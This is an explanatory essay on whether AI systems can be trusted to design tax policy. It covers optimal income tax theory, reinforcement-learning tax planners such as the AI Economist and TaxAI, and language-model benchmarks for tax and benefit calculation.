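# Can an AI system be trusted to design a tax policy?

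## What does designing a tax involve, and how is it done without AI?

A tax is a compulsory payment to the state. Its designer has to choose the tax base, which is what the state taxes, such as wages, company profits, spending or land, and the rates. An income tax usually has several rates, and its tax schedule lists the income brackets with the marginal tax rate in each. A marginal tax rate is the share of the next unit of income that goes in tax. Someone who owes nothing on the first $20,000 and 30 per cent on everything above it has a marginal rate of 30 per cent at an income of $50,000, but pays 18 per cent of their total income in tax. The designer also needs a revenue target and a view about who should gain, because a schedule that takes money mainly from high earners can raise the same sum as one that takes it from nearly everybody.

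Tax design is easy to confuse with forecasting and collection. Forecasting takes the rules as given and predicts how much money they will bring in. Collection means registering taxpayers, withholding tax from wages and auditing returns. An AI system that predicts next year's receipts or picks which returns to audit makes no design choice. Design still depends on both, because nobody can compare two tax schedules without some forecast of what each would raise, and people respond to high rates by hiding income when a state collects badly. But unlike a forecaster or an auditor, a designer needs an opinion about what the tax is for to do the job well.

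People can hand more or less of the design to an AI. At the lowest level, officials supply a tax schedule and some assumptions, and the AI calculates the consequences. At the next level, the AI proposes schedules and gives reasons, and a minister or legislature accepts or rejects them. Beyond that, the AI chooses the rates itself within limits that people set, as several research simulations already do. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), people fix the income brackets and a trained planner (the part of the model that sets taxes) picks only the rate for each. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers written instructions, as the planner and caps each yearly change to a bracket's rate at 20 percentage points.

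In the most automated case, the AI resets tax rates as the economy changes, without a new human decision each time. The United States already adjusts its bracket thresholds automatically for inflation every year, but the formula it uses does only that, and anyone with the price index can check it.

### Redistribution against incentives

Most of the difficulty in tax design comes from the conflict between redistributing income and encouraging people to earn it. An extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which is a reason to tax high incomes and give the money to people with less. But taxing additional earnings also gives people less reason to earn more, and if they earn less, there is less to redistribute. In *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* (1976), Nicholas Stern described this as a trade-off between the distribution of the cake and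 its size. He added that he meant his models to help people understand the argument, not to recommend rates to the Treasury.

Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, turned the conflict into a solvable mathematical problem. He assumes that the state can observe people's income but not their ability. Ideally it would tax people on what they could earn, since nobody could reduce that tax by working less. In his model, each person has a skill level and chooses how long to work. Income is skill multiplied by time, so income alone doesn't reveal skill. The state announces a tax schedule, and everybody then picks the hours that suit them best under it. The state wants the schedule whose outcome scores highest on a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's outcomes into one score so that the state can rank policies. (Which formula to use is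 a moral choice, and Mirrlees takes it as given.) A highly skilled person can always work short hours and pass for someone less able, so the schedule has to leave skilled people enough reward to make that unattractive.

Mirrlees also calculated what a state that could observe people's skill would do, to measure how much is lost when it can't. In one of his cases, everyone would consume the same amount and only people above a certain skill level would work, which would leave them worse off than the rest. No income tax can produce that result, because skilled people would pretend to be less skilled.

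Mirrlees found that an income tax could achieve only modest results. He admitted that he had expected "an argument for high tax rates" and did not get one. His best schedules were close to a flat rate combined with a cash payment to everybody, and the marginal rate peaked at a fairly low income and fell from there. When he assumed a much wider spread of skills, however, tax rates came out high and about 27 per cent of the population did no work. The best schedule therefore depends heavily on the distribution of skill, which nobody can observe.

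### The best top rate, step by step

Saez (2000; journal version 2001), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, rebuilt the theory from quantities that economists can estimate from tax records. His method, now called the Saez formula, changes one rate in a tax schedule slightly and adds up the effects. At the best schedule, the effects sum to zero, because otherwise another small change would improve it.

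Suppose the top bracket starts at $400,000, the people in it earn $1.2 million on average, and the state raises their marginal rate from 50 to 51 per cent. If nobody reacts, each pays on average an extra 1 per cent of the $800,000 above the threshold, or $8,000. Economists call this the mechanical gain.

People react to tax changes, and the elasticity of taxable income measures how much. It is the percentage change in reported income when the share kept after tax rises by one per cent. Raising the tax rate from 50 to 51 per cent cuts the share kept from 50 cents in the dollar to 49, a fall of 2 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.25, reported income then falls by 0.5 per cent, or $6,000, and the state loses the tax on that money, about $3,000. This loss offsets part of the mechanical gain, leaving the state about $5,000 ahead per top earner.

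As the tax rate rises, each further increase loses more revenue relative to what it gains. One more percentage point is a larger proportional cut when people keep 27 cents of an extra dollar than when they keep 50, and the government loses more tax on each dollar they stop earning. With the same incomes, raising the rate from 73 to 74 per cent gains $8,000 and loses about $8,100, while raising it from 80 to 81 per cent gains $8,000 and loses $12,000.

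That gives the rate for a government that wants only revenue. Most governments care at least a little about what the tax costs the people who pay it, and Saez represents this with a welfare weight, g. If g is 0.2, the government treats a dollar taken from a top earner as a loss worth 20 cents of public money, so the $8,000 counts as only $6,400. For a small change in the rate, the income that top earners decide not to earn adds nothing to this loss, because someone who drops their last hour of work over a one-point rise was nearly indifferent about working it.

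Setting the weighted gain equal to the behavioural loss gives the formula:

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

Here t is the best marginal rate on top incomes, g is the welfare weight on top earners, e is their elasticity of taxable income, and a describes how thin the top of the income distribution is. The value of a is the average income in the bracket divided by the average amount above the threshold, so $1.2 million over $800,000 gives 1.5. When a is low, people in the bracket earn far more than the threshold, so a higher rate applies to a lot of income. The rate t combines all taxes on an additional dollar of earnings, including payroll and sales taxes, so it is higher than the income tax rate that would appear in the law.

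| Elasticity e | a = 1.5, g = 0 | a = 1.5, g = 0.5 | a = 2, g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% | 57% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 33% |

The first two columns of rates repeat each other one row apart because different combinations of weight and elasticity can produce the same rate. A government arrives at 57 per cent if it gives top earners' losses half weight and believes the elasticity is 0.25, or if it gives those losses no weight and believes the elasticity is 0.5. Nobody can tell from the rate alone whether it reflects the designer's moral view or an empirical one.

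Saez found that a was about 2 for American wage income in 1992 and 1993, and broader measures of income have since given about 1.5. In his data, average income above any threshold from $150,000 up to around $30 million was about twice the threshold. He therefore judged the well-known theorem that the best marginal rate at the very top is zero to be of no practical interest. The theorem is correct, but it applies only to the single highest earner.

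The same analysis of a small rate increase applies at lower incomes. Raising the rate in one narrow bracket discourages only the people inside that bracket from earning more, while everyone above it pays more tax without facing a higher marginal rate. High rates therefore make most sense at incomes that few people have and many people exceed. In the American data, the ratio of people above a bracket to people in it is very high at low incomes, falls until about $80,000, rises again until about $200,000 and then levels off. If everybody had the same elasticity, this pattern would favour rates that climb between $80,000 and $200,000.

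Saez's full version also includes the income effect, which is that a tax makes people poorer, so they may work more to make up the difference. This differs from the substitution effect, where people work less because they keep less of what they earn for each extra hour. The short formula above ignores the income effect, and this omission turns out to matter.

### How strongly do people respond?

Given a and g, the top rate depends only on e, and economists do not agree on its value. In *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, Neisser (2021) gathered 1,720 estimates from 61 studies. Nine in ten lie between −1 and 1. The average is 0.287 for studies that measure income before deductions and 0.403 for those that measure it after. With a at 1.5 and g at zero, those averages would give top rates of 70 and 62 per cent. But the averages describe taxpayers in general, and top earners may well behave differently.

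Elasticity estimates vary partly because studies measure different things. Income after deductions responds more to tax rates than income before deductions, since people can change what they deduct as well as what they earn. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2011), in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, separate three responses that a single elasticity combines: top earners may work less, avoid tax, or bargain less hard over pay. They argue that only the first is a real limit on the top rate. The state can reduce avoidance by closing loopholes, and if an executive gives up on a raise that would have come at the expense of colleagues or shareholders, the economy is no poorer. So an elasticity of 0.5 could imply a top rate of 57 per cent or a much higher one, depending on which responses produce it. Elasticities also vary by tax base and country. For company profits, *The Elasticity of Corporate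 Taxable Income Across Countries* (2026) reports elasticities from 0.08 to 1.9 across sixteen countries.

Estimates also differ because studies cover different lengths of time. Extra effort at work often raises earnings years later, when someone changes jobs, and a study that follows people only briefly after a reform will miss this. Kleven, Kreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Micro versus Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, used Danish records of people who switched jobs and found a long-run elasticity of earnings of around 0.5, against roughly 0.2 in the short run. In the formula, the long-run figure gives a tax rate of 57 per cent and the short-run figure gives 77 per cent. The Danish long-run estimate is at the top of the range Saez considered plausible in 2000.

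Researchers also have to separate responses to a tax reform from other changes in income. People with unusually high incomes in one year tend to earn less the next, whatever happens to taxes, and top incomes may grow faster than others for reasons unrelated to tax. Neisser found that richer controls for past income always lower the estimated elasticity, and that it remains unclear which controls are right. Depending on the specification, the average elasticity of income after deductions could be anywhere from 0.074 to 0.827. Neisser also found signs of selective reporting. Statistically significant results appear too often, and estimates cluster between 0 and 0.4 and just below 1, where theory and earlier work suggest they should be.

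Estimates of a tax's effects can depend heavily on method, as a recent study of Norway's 2006 cut in marginal rates on middle and high incomes shows. In *Substitution and Income Effects of Labor Income Taxation*, Graber, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) compared people who lived through the cut with earlier cohorts who saw no reform. They estimated an average elasticity of about 0.21, but it was under 0.1 at the median income and 0.35 at the 90th percentile. They estimated the income effect from lottery winners, who cut their earnings by about 0.26 kroner for each extra krone of unearned income. From these estimates, they calculate that raising one more krone from middle and high earners costs the economy about 1.1 kroner in lost efficiency, and that lower marginal rates on incomes above 650,000 kroner would bring in more revenue. A conventional calculation using the same reform and tax records,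 but with a single elasticity of 0.16 and no income effect, puts the cost at 0.23 to 0.28 kroner and does not find that lowering those rates would raise revenue.

*Is the Elasticity of Taxable Income Mostly an Income Effect?* (Dufour-Simard, Michaud and Smart, 2025) studies changes to top-bracket taxes in four Canadian provinces between 2013 and 2016. The estimated elasticity was 0.10 for incomes below $200,000 and 0.98 above that when income effects were ignored. But the provinces' top rates began at different thresholds, so the same rise in the rate added much more to some people's bills than to others'. Using this difference to separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the size of the bill changed the estimates to 0.17 and 0.59. People whose bills rose more reported less income, whereas the Norwegian lottery results would suggest the reverse, since winners earned less when they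 had more money.

The Canadian team offers two explanations: people with bigger bills put more effort into avoidance, or people respond only to reforms large enough to notice. The January 2026 version, which TaxProf Blog's *Dufour, Michaud & Smart* (2026) summarises, favours the second. If that is right, the elasticity depends on the tax's design, and an estimate from a reform with a high threshold could mislead someone planning a tax with a low one.

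Researchers seem unlikely ever to settle on a single estimate of the elasticity. In a summary for the website Austaxpolicy, Neisser suggests reporting a range of estimates and warns researchers to choose the elasticity carefully when calibrating a model of the best tax. Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches real data, and anyone who builds a model of taxpayers has to do it, with or without AI.

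### What the formula leaves out

Mirrlees listed his model's omissions at the start. His economy is timeless, so nobody saves, trains for a better job or moves income from one year to the next. Nobody can emigrate, which he called "another assumption one would rather not make", because the threat of migration holds down top rates in many countries. Each person's hourly pay stays the same however much they work. Running the tax costs nothing, and the state observes every income correctly. The Saez formula doesn't require knowing people's skills, but it keeps most of the other assumptions. In a later survey with Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz, Saez set out the assumptions under which the elasticity is enough to judge a tax, and discussed what else economists must estimate when those assumptions fail.

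Saez's model leaves out links between people that can change the answer. Workers hire, supply and depend on one another, so when top earners cut back, others may lose income too. *Tax Incidence and Implications* extends the model to allow for this. In the extended model, the other 99 per cent of the population bear part of a tax on the top 1 per cent, and the best top rate is lower than the simple formula gives. Karten and colleagues object that the elasticity itself shifts when tax rates change, so a figure estimated under the old rates becomes unreliable under the new ones.

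Economists can repair such omissions one at a time, as the work on the other 99 per cent does. Repairing several at once is much harder, because the equations soon stop having solutions that anyone can write down. AI methods are meant to get around this problem by using a simulated economy, a computer model in which artificial people work, earn, trade and pay tax. The model can include many of these features together, though somebody still has to choose the right ones, and a program can search it for good tax rates by trial and error. Zheng and colleagues included trading and ten tax years in theirs for this reason, but they state that nobody should apply its results to the real world.

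### What "trust" could mean

Trusting an AI to design a tax could mean only trusting it to find the best answer in its own model. The 73 per cent rate passes that test, because no other rate raises more revenue when a is 1.5, g is zero and the elasticity is 0.25. Trust could also mean trusting that the model fits the world, and 73 per cent fails that test if the true elasticity is 0.5. Even a model that fits the world today can give an answer that fails when conditions change unexpectedly. For example, if a neighbouring country halved its top rate and high earners started to leave, a tax schedule from a model without migration would give no guidance on how to respond.

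Tax records can't supply the value of g in the formula, because g expresses how much a society cares about a loss to its richest members. For the choice of g to be legitimate, people may reasonably want it made by someone they can vote out of office, even if an AI system does the arithmetic well.

The more of a tax's design officials delegate to an AI, the more requirements the AI has to meet. If they use it as a calculator, its sums need to be right, and they can apply their own judgment to everything else. If it resets the rates by itself, its search, model, robustness and authority all have to be sound, because no official reviews its decisions before they affect taxpayers.

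## How can reinforcement learning find a tax schedule?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. In tax design, the actions are tax rates and the reward is the score on a social welfare function.

No government could try out thousands of tax schedules on its citizens, so the trials take place in a simulated economy. The simulated people need a way to react to schedules that no real country has ever had. In the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues use what researchers call two-level learning. Simulated workers learn to do as well as they can for themselves under whatever taxes they face, while the planner learns which taxes lead to a high welfare score, given how the workers behave.

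### Workers, houses and seven tax rates

The main simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid on which four or ten workers walk around collecting wood and stone. A worker can sell these to other workers for up to 10 coins a unit, or use one of each to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Every action takes some labour. A worker's utility falls with labour and rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less than the one before. The workers learn to specialise without being programmed to. The less skilled gather and sell materials, and the most skilled buy them and build.

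Each simulation lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal rate for each of seven fixed income brackets, from 0 to 100 percent in multiples of 5. That allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, the workers pay tax on what they earned, and the government shares out the revenue equally. The planner can observe incomes, possessions and market prices but, as in Mirrlees's model, not skill.

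Zheng and colleagues tried two welfare functions. One, which they call utilitarian, averages the workers' utilities and gives more weight to workers with less. The other multiplies equality by productivity:

score = (1 − G × N / (N − 1)) × total coins

N is the number of workers and G is the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. If four workers hold 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins, G is 0.45, equality (the part in brackets) is 0.4 and the score is 40. If a tax leaves them with 15, 15, 15 and 45 coins, the economy shrinks by a tenth, but equality rises to 0.67 and the score rises to 60, so a planner with this objective would choose the tax.

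The workers and the planner each choose actions using a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The network takes in what the worker or planner can observe and gives a probability for each possible action. A worker has 50 possible actions. The program draws an action using these probabilities, runs the economy forward and compares the reward with a prediction. It then adjusts the network to make actions that earned more than predicted more likely. The workers' inputs include current tax rates, so workers can learn to behave differently under different schedules.

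All the workers share a single network, and they act differently only because their skills, locations and possessions differ. This saves a lot of computing, but it makes the problem easier than it would be in a real economy. As *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, no worker can learn something before its competitors do, and training one agent against copies of itself makes shared conventions easier to reach.

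### Why the training is unstable

In two-level learning, the planner and the workers can't rely on fixed rules as a program learning to play Go can. Whenever the planner changes a rate, it changes what the workers get for working, and whenever the workers change their behaviour, they change what each rate achieves.

Training can go wrong in at least two ways. At first the workers act almost at random, so they spend effort and earn little. If taxes then take most of their earnings, they learn by trial and error to do nothing, and so never find out that building houses pays. The planner can also start learning too early. Before the workers have learned to work less when taxes are high, a 90 per cent rate seems to do no harm, so the planner moves towards it. The apparent gain disappears once the workers learn to work less.

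Zheng and colleagues train the system in two phases to keep learning stable. For the first 50 million steps there are no taxes, and the penalty for labour rises gradually so that workers can learn how to earn before effort is heavily penalised. The second phase adds taxes and lasts another billion steps, with a cap on the highest rate that starts low and rises. The training program also gives the planner an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability across many actions, so that it picks rates nearly at random early in this phase. The bonus shrinks as training continues.

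The method depends on random taxes. Zheng and colleagues explain in a 2021 version of the paper that these give workers experience of a wide range of schedules, so that they already respond sensibly to whatever the planner tries later. Mirrlees assumed that everyone picks the best hours under the announced schedule, but here the workers must learn to do roughly that through practice before the planner can learn anything useful from them. The planner's score falls while random taxes are introduced, and starts to rise after about 30 million steps. When the team reduced the randomness too quickly, the planner failed to improve.

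### What the experiments found

The team first tested the method on a problem they already knew the answer to. In a one-step economy, 100 workers with different hourly wages each decide once how long to work, after the planner has set the rates. Nobody trades, and no worker's choice affects another's. Utility rises in direct proportion to income, so there is no income effect, and the short version of the Saez formula applies. Over five training runs, the AI planner arrived at nearly the same schedule as the formula, with no significant difference in welfare. Welfare was much lower with no taxes or with a simplified version of the US federal schedule. This is good evidence that the search works, but the test couldn't have shown that the AI designs better taxes than the formula, because the formula is already right in this economy.

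In Gather-Trade-Build, where the formula's assumptions fail, Zheng and colleagues found that the AI planner did better:

| Gain over the Saez tax | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian welfare | more than 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | more than 12% | 8.6% |

These are averages over ten training runs, and the differences are statistically significant. The team also tried four maps on which water cuts some of the ten workers off from the wood. The AI planner had the highest average score on all four, but on one map its lead over the US federal schedule in equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

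With four workers, the schedule that won has its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low rates in the brackets on either side. The team could offer no intuitive explanation for schedules like this. The winning schedule transfers 46 per cent more from the most skilled worker to the others than the baselines do.

In the first version of the work, from April 2020, Zheng and colleagues reported a larger headline gain among simulated workers, a 16 per cent improvement over the Saez tax in the trade-off between equality and productivity. Their schedule had a higher top rate than the baselines. They also tested it on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earned money by playing. With these human players, the AI schedule roughly matched the Saez tax on the same trade-off and did better on welfare weighted towards low incomes.

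### Why the Saez formula fell short

To apply the formula, the team needed the elasticity of income in their economy. They estimated it much as an economist would, by running the economy under a range of flat taxes and measuring how total income changed with the share that workers kept. This gave an elasticity of about 0.87. They then tried many values in the formula and found that about 3 led to the highest welfare. In the top-rate formula with a at 1.5 and g at zero, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the rate from 43 per cent to 18 per cent.

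Zheng and colleagues attribute the mismatch largely to trade between workers. When the planner raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled worker pays it directly. But that worker then builds less and buys less wood and stone, so prices and sales fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less even though their incomes are far below the bracket. The Saez formula ignores these effects on other workers. Using a higher elasticity roughly corrects for this, because it makes the estimated harm from the tax larger than the payer's own response suggests.

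Trade probably explains only part of the error. The flat-tax estimate uses the total income of all the workers, so it already includes what the gatherers lose when the builders buy less, but it doesn't capture that the loss falls on the poorest workers, who count most in the utilitarian score. A schedule with brackets, unlike a flat tax, also gives workers a reason to shift income between years, and they learned to do so. Finally, extra coins are worth less to richer workers in this economy, which creates an income effect that the team's version of the formula leaves out. The experiment shows that the formula can go badly wrong even with an honestly estimated elasticity, but not how much of the error comes from trade.

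### Were the baselines fair?

The team gave the Saez tax one advantage by using the elasticity that performed best for each map and each objective, which no finance ministry could know in advance. With the estimated elasticity of 0.87, the Saez tax would have lost by more.

In other ways the comparison favoured the AI. The Saez formula had to use one elasticity for all incomes, because estimates for separate income levels were too noisy and destabilised the training. Its welfare weights also stayed the same whichever objective the team was measuring. The AI has its largest lead on equality times productivity, but the planner was trained directly on that score, while the Saez tax was designed for a different objective and had only its elasticity adjusted. With ten workers, the US federal schedule, which was not designed for Gather-Trade-Build, often beat the Saez tax on this measure.

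The Saez tax in these experiments is also very different from the one Saez proposed for the United States. The team capped the skill of the best workers, which removes the long tail of very high incomes. Without that tail, the formula gives rates that fall as income rises.

The comparison lacks a useful baseline, the best fixed schedule that a simpler search could find over the same seven rates. The AI planner can respond every year to prices and possessions as well as incomes, while the Saez tax responds only to incomes. Without that baseline, it is hard to know whether the AI did better because it searched well or because it had more information. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, seems right to call the result "suggestive rather than decisive", on the grounds that the ranking depends on the welfare function and on workers having no responses beyond those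 in the simulation.

### TaxAI: more households and more taxes

A simulation of four workers building houses is much simpler than a national economy. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied two-level learning to the Bewley–Aiyagari model, which economists already use to study saving and inequality. Households' earning power rises and falls unpredictably, and each household has a small chance of becoming a "super-star" that earns many times the average. Households can't borrow, so they save partly to protect themselves against bad years. Each year they choose how long to work and how much to save. A firm turns labour and capital into output, and a bank lends the households' savings to the firm and the government. The starting conditions come from the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, which covers American households.

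The government taxes income, wealth and spending, but it doesn't set separate rates for brackets. It chooses two numbers for the income tax, two for the wealth tax and the share of output that it spends. The income tax numbers give this marginal rate at income i:

marginal rate = 1 − (1 − τ) × i^(−ξ)

When average income is set to 1, τ is the marginal rate at the average and ξ controls how steeply the rate climbs. With τ at 0.3 and ξ at 0.1, someone on half the average income faces a rate of 25 per cent, and someone on ten times the average faces 44 per cent. Using only two parameters keeps the search small, but the rate can only rise or fall steadily with income, which rules out a schedule with a hump in the middle, like the one that won in Gather-Trade-Build.

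Mi and colleagues compared seven reinforcement learning methods with two older approaches: a free market without taxes, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates found so far. Here is the output per household, in millions, that some of the methods achieved when the goal was to maximise GDP:

| Method | 10 households | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
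| Free market | 1.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 170 | 15 | no result | no result |
| IPPO (each agent learns separately) | 5.0 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| MADDPG (agents share information in training) | 3.2 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| HATRPO (built for agents that differ) | 32 | 17 | 20 | no result |
| BMFAC (agents respond to averages) | 4.0 | 12 | 12 | no result |

With 10,000 households, only two of the seven learning methods, IPPO and MADDPG, produced results. BMFAC did not, although it uses averages to handle large populations. With ten households, the genetic algorithm beat the best learning method by a factor of five. Rawat's claim that the learning methods uniformly beat the older ones on welfare is true of the average welfare score with 100 households, but the genetic algorithm left less wealth inequality than three of the learning methods did.

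It is also unclear how much of the difference in scores comes from the tax policies. Each method trains the households as well as the government, so a high score may come mostly from households that are better at working and saving. And the free market is a very weak baseline. In the welfare task with 100 households, its economy lasted only one of a possible 300 years before breaking the simulation's rules.

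The choice of goal greatly affected how households fared. When Mi and colleagues trained MADDPG to maximise GDP, yearly utility was 8.7 for the richest tenth of households, −24.1 for the middle group and −25.6 for the poorest half. Most households worked more and consumed less, which raised output but lowered their utility.

*Learning Macroeconomic Policies through Dynamic Stackelberg Mean-Field Games* (2024), the successor to *TaxAI*, changes how the government and the households train. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and followers respond. The program fixes the government's policy while the households learn to respond to it, then fixes the households' behavior while the government improves its policy. "Mean-field" means that each household reacts to a summary of the whole population, so the program doesn't have to track every pair of households, which would be about half a million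 pairs for 1,000 households.

According to Rawat, the resulting tax policy produced four times as much output per person in TaxAI as the Saez tax, and nineteen times as much as the 2022 US federal schedule. No real tax reform has multiplied a country's output by nineteen, so that figure probably reflects how badly the US schedule fits this simulated economy. The Saez formula also isn't designed to maximise output.

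### How much depends on luck

Training involves a lot of randomness, which comes from a random-number generator started with a number called a seed. The seed determines the starting conditions, the economic shocks and the course of the learning, so training again with the same settings but a different seed can lead to a different tax policy.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured how much this matters in an extended version of TaxAI with 100 households. Sharma tested the effect of letting the government pay a universal basic income, an equal sum to every household, and ran each of 22 seeds once with the basic income and once without.

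When the government's goal combined output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth by 0.039 on average. Comparing each run with its twin gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.052 for the reduction. Treating the runs as unrelated, as most studies do, gives an interval from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018, which is too wide to establish whether the basic income reduces inequality. Sharma would have needed about twenty times as many runs to get the narrower interval without comparing twins.

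Pairing helps this much because the seed often affects the outcome more than the policy does. Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few fiscal regimes and that the seed largely determines which one. With the combined goal, the typical change in GDP from adding a basic income was only about 6 per cent as large as the typical difference between seeds.

Pairing makes it easier to compare two options, but a government that chose a policy by training its planner once would get whichever regime the seed led to. It would have to train the planner many times and compare the scores to find out whether another regime was better.

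The AI Economist seems to produce more consistent schedules. Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between schedules from different runs. The median was 0.15 for runs in the same setting and 0.57 for runs in different settings. If all seven tax rates differed by the same amount, a distance of 0.15 would correspond to about 6 percentage points per rate, and 0.57 to about 22. Differences of 6 points would still matter to taxpayers, but runs in the same setting produced similar schedules.

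Even when the runs agree, the answer might not be an equilibrium, a state in which nobody could do better by changing their own behaviour. Rawat notes that papers in this field use "convergence" to mean only that "training stopped changing the policy". Rawat adds that none of the papers that use a warm-up phase, including the AI Economist, tests whether the result depends on the starting point. This criticism is slightly unfair to Zheng and colleagues, who repeated every experiment with five or ten seeds, though always with the same staged training.

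### Governments that compete

TaxAI has a single government, and capital cannot leave its economy. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives several groups of households a government each and lets capital, but not households, move between groups. A group whose capital tax is above the average loses capital in proportion to the difference. At full mobility, a government that taxes capital at 5 percentage points above the average loses 5 per cent of its capital stock that year.

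Training must proceed in stages here too. Capital barely moves in the early episodes and becomes slightly more mobile with each one, so every government learns to deal with its own households before it faces rivals. Each government also holds its taxes fixed for ten years at a time while the households adjust.

With two groups, the new method produced 4.1 per cent more GDP than IPPO and about 5 per cent less income and wealth inequality, but households consumed 4.8 per cent less. It beat the other two methods on GDP by under 1 per cent. With five groups, it clearly produced the lowest inequality and the highest consumption, but also the lowest GDP, about 8 per cent below the best method. Guo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and don't claim their method is better on every measure.

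Guo and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals from 20 seeds, but the seeds vary only the test economies in which they ran the finished policies. The intervals therefore leave out random variation in training and can't show whether training again from scratch would have produced similar policies. The team also ran its method with up to 50 groups, but for more than five groups it reports only the taxes and savings rates the method chose, not how the economies performed.

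### What has scaled

Simulated economies have grown from four workers to 10,000 households and now include wealth taxes, survey data and rival governments, but the methods for checking their results have not improved at the same pace. The AI Economist was tested in a one-step economy where the right answer was already known. TaxAI and the multi-group game have no such test. Both mainly compare algorithms with one another, so their results show which method scored highest but not how close it came to the best possible tax. The AI Economist's gain over the Saez tax in utilitarian welfare also fell from 8 to 2 per cent when the number of workers rose from four to ten, and the comparison did not include more than ten workers.

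Staged training is still based more on experience than on theory. Rawat cites a simulation by Curry and colleagues, with 100 workers, ten firms and a government, in which learning produced no interesting behaviour until the team introduced the groups in phases. Nobody can yet predict which phases a new simulated economy will need, or whether a different order would lead to different taxes.

Reinforcement learning also has no advantage where conventional methods work. Rawat tested both on a textbook economy with a single household. A conventional solver took 14 seconds. One learning method took 33 seconds per run and did about as well, and another took almost ten minutes and did slightly worse. The case for reinforcement learning is therefore strongest in economies too complicated for the conventional solver, where there is no exact answer to check its results against.

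## Can a language model design a tax?

The planner in the AI Economist starts with no information about taxes and needs about a billion simulated steps to find a good schedule. A language model's training text includes tax codes, economics papers and arguments about both, so it can propose a plausible schedule on its first attempt and give reasons for it. A plausible schedule can still be bad, and to judge whether it is, a designer has to be able to work out what a household would pay.

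### Working out what a household owes

*PolicyBench* (2026) tests whether language models can calculate taxes and benefits. It was made by PolicyEngine, which makes free software for the same calculations. The benchmark describes 100 American households to a model and asks for 18 outputs, such as federal income tax, tax credits, benefits and state tax. The households come from survey data, the rules are those of 2026, and the models must answer without tools. On 30 September 2026, the best of 46 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, matched the reference answer exactly in 95.0 per cent of cases, at a cost of about 3 cents per household. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 93.7 per cent.

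These scores vary with the model version and the test's settings. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released a week after GPT-6 Sol, got only 90.6 per cent. Claude Opus 5 got 84.0 per cent when the test's settings switched off its extended thinking and 90.0 per cent when they left it on.

If 5 per cent of the answers are wrong, a million households receiving 18 figures each would get about 900,000 wrong figures. The number of households affected depends on how the errors are distributed. Only about 40 per cent of households would have all their figures right if the errors were independent, compared with 95 per cent if the errors were concentrated in as few households as possible.

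In tax design, whether a model's errors cancel out matters more than how many it makes. If a model overestimates half of all tax bills by $100 and underestimates the rest by $100, its estimate of total revenue is still correct. But some errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. In a small pilot for an early version of the benchmark, GPT-5.2 missed food assistance (SNAP) entirely. Because families lose SNAP as they earn more, a designer that leaves out the programme will overestimate how much poor workers keep of an extra dollar.

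The kinds of error have changed as models have improved. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025) found that the best models got less than a third of federal returns right. The models misused tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility. *TaxLab*, a harder test from Columbia University's DAPLab, gives newer models 55 invented taxpayers and withholds some of the facts, so the model has to notice what is missing and ask. Claude Fable 5.1 filled in 91.9 per cent of the checked fields correctly. But no model got every checked field right in more than 64.0 per cent of returns, the rate Claude Opus 5.5 achieved.

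The strongest models now make most of their mistakes in a few parts of the law. In TaxLab, Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical expenses was 5.2 times its average. Access to official tax guidance raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points, so some errors come from not having the relevant rule available. In Vals AI's tests of AI agents on tax research, calculation was the easiest category, with a best score of 88 per cent. The hardest was working out which of several conflicting authorities prevails, with a best score of 71 per cent.

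Some of the remaining errors may lie in the reference answers rather than the models' answers. In its documentation for *PolicyBench*, PolicyEngine describes the reference answers as its own software's outputs, "not administrative truth". A model that applies a rule correctly loses marks if the software has that rule wrong.

### Letting the model use tax software

The obvious remedy is to have the language model run a microsimulation model instead of doing the sums itself. This software applies the tax and benefit rules to a large sample of households and adds up the results for the whole population. When an official asks, for example, what would happen if a child credit became fully refundable, the language model turns the question into changes to the software's settings, runs the software, and explains the output. The same settings always give the same numbers, and anyone can check them.

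In early results, *PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026) reported that three models came within 10 per cent of the reference answer in 62 to 71 per cent of cases on their own, and in 100 per cent of cases with PolicyEngine as a tool. The 100 per cent score was almost guaranteed, because the test compared PolicyEngine's output with reference answers that PolicyEngine had also supplied. The test program took each answer straight from the tool's output and ignored what the model wrote afterwards. If a model left out the household's details, the program filled them in.

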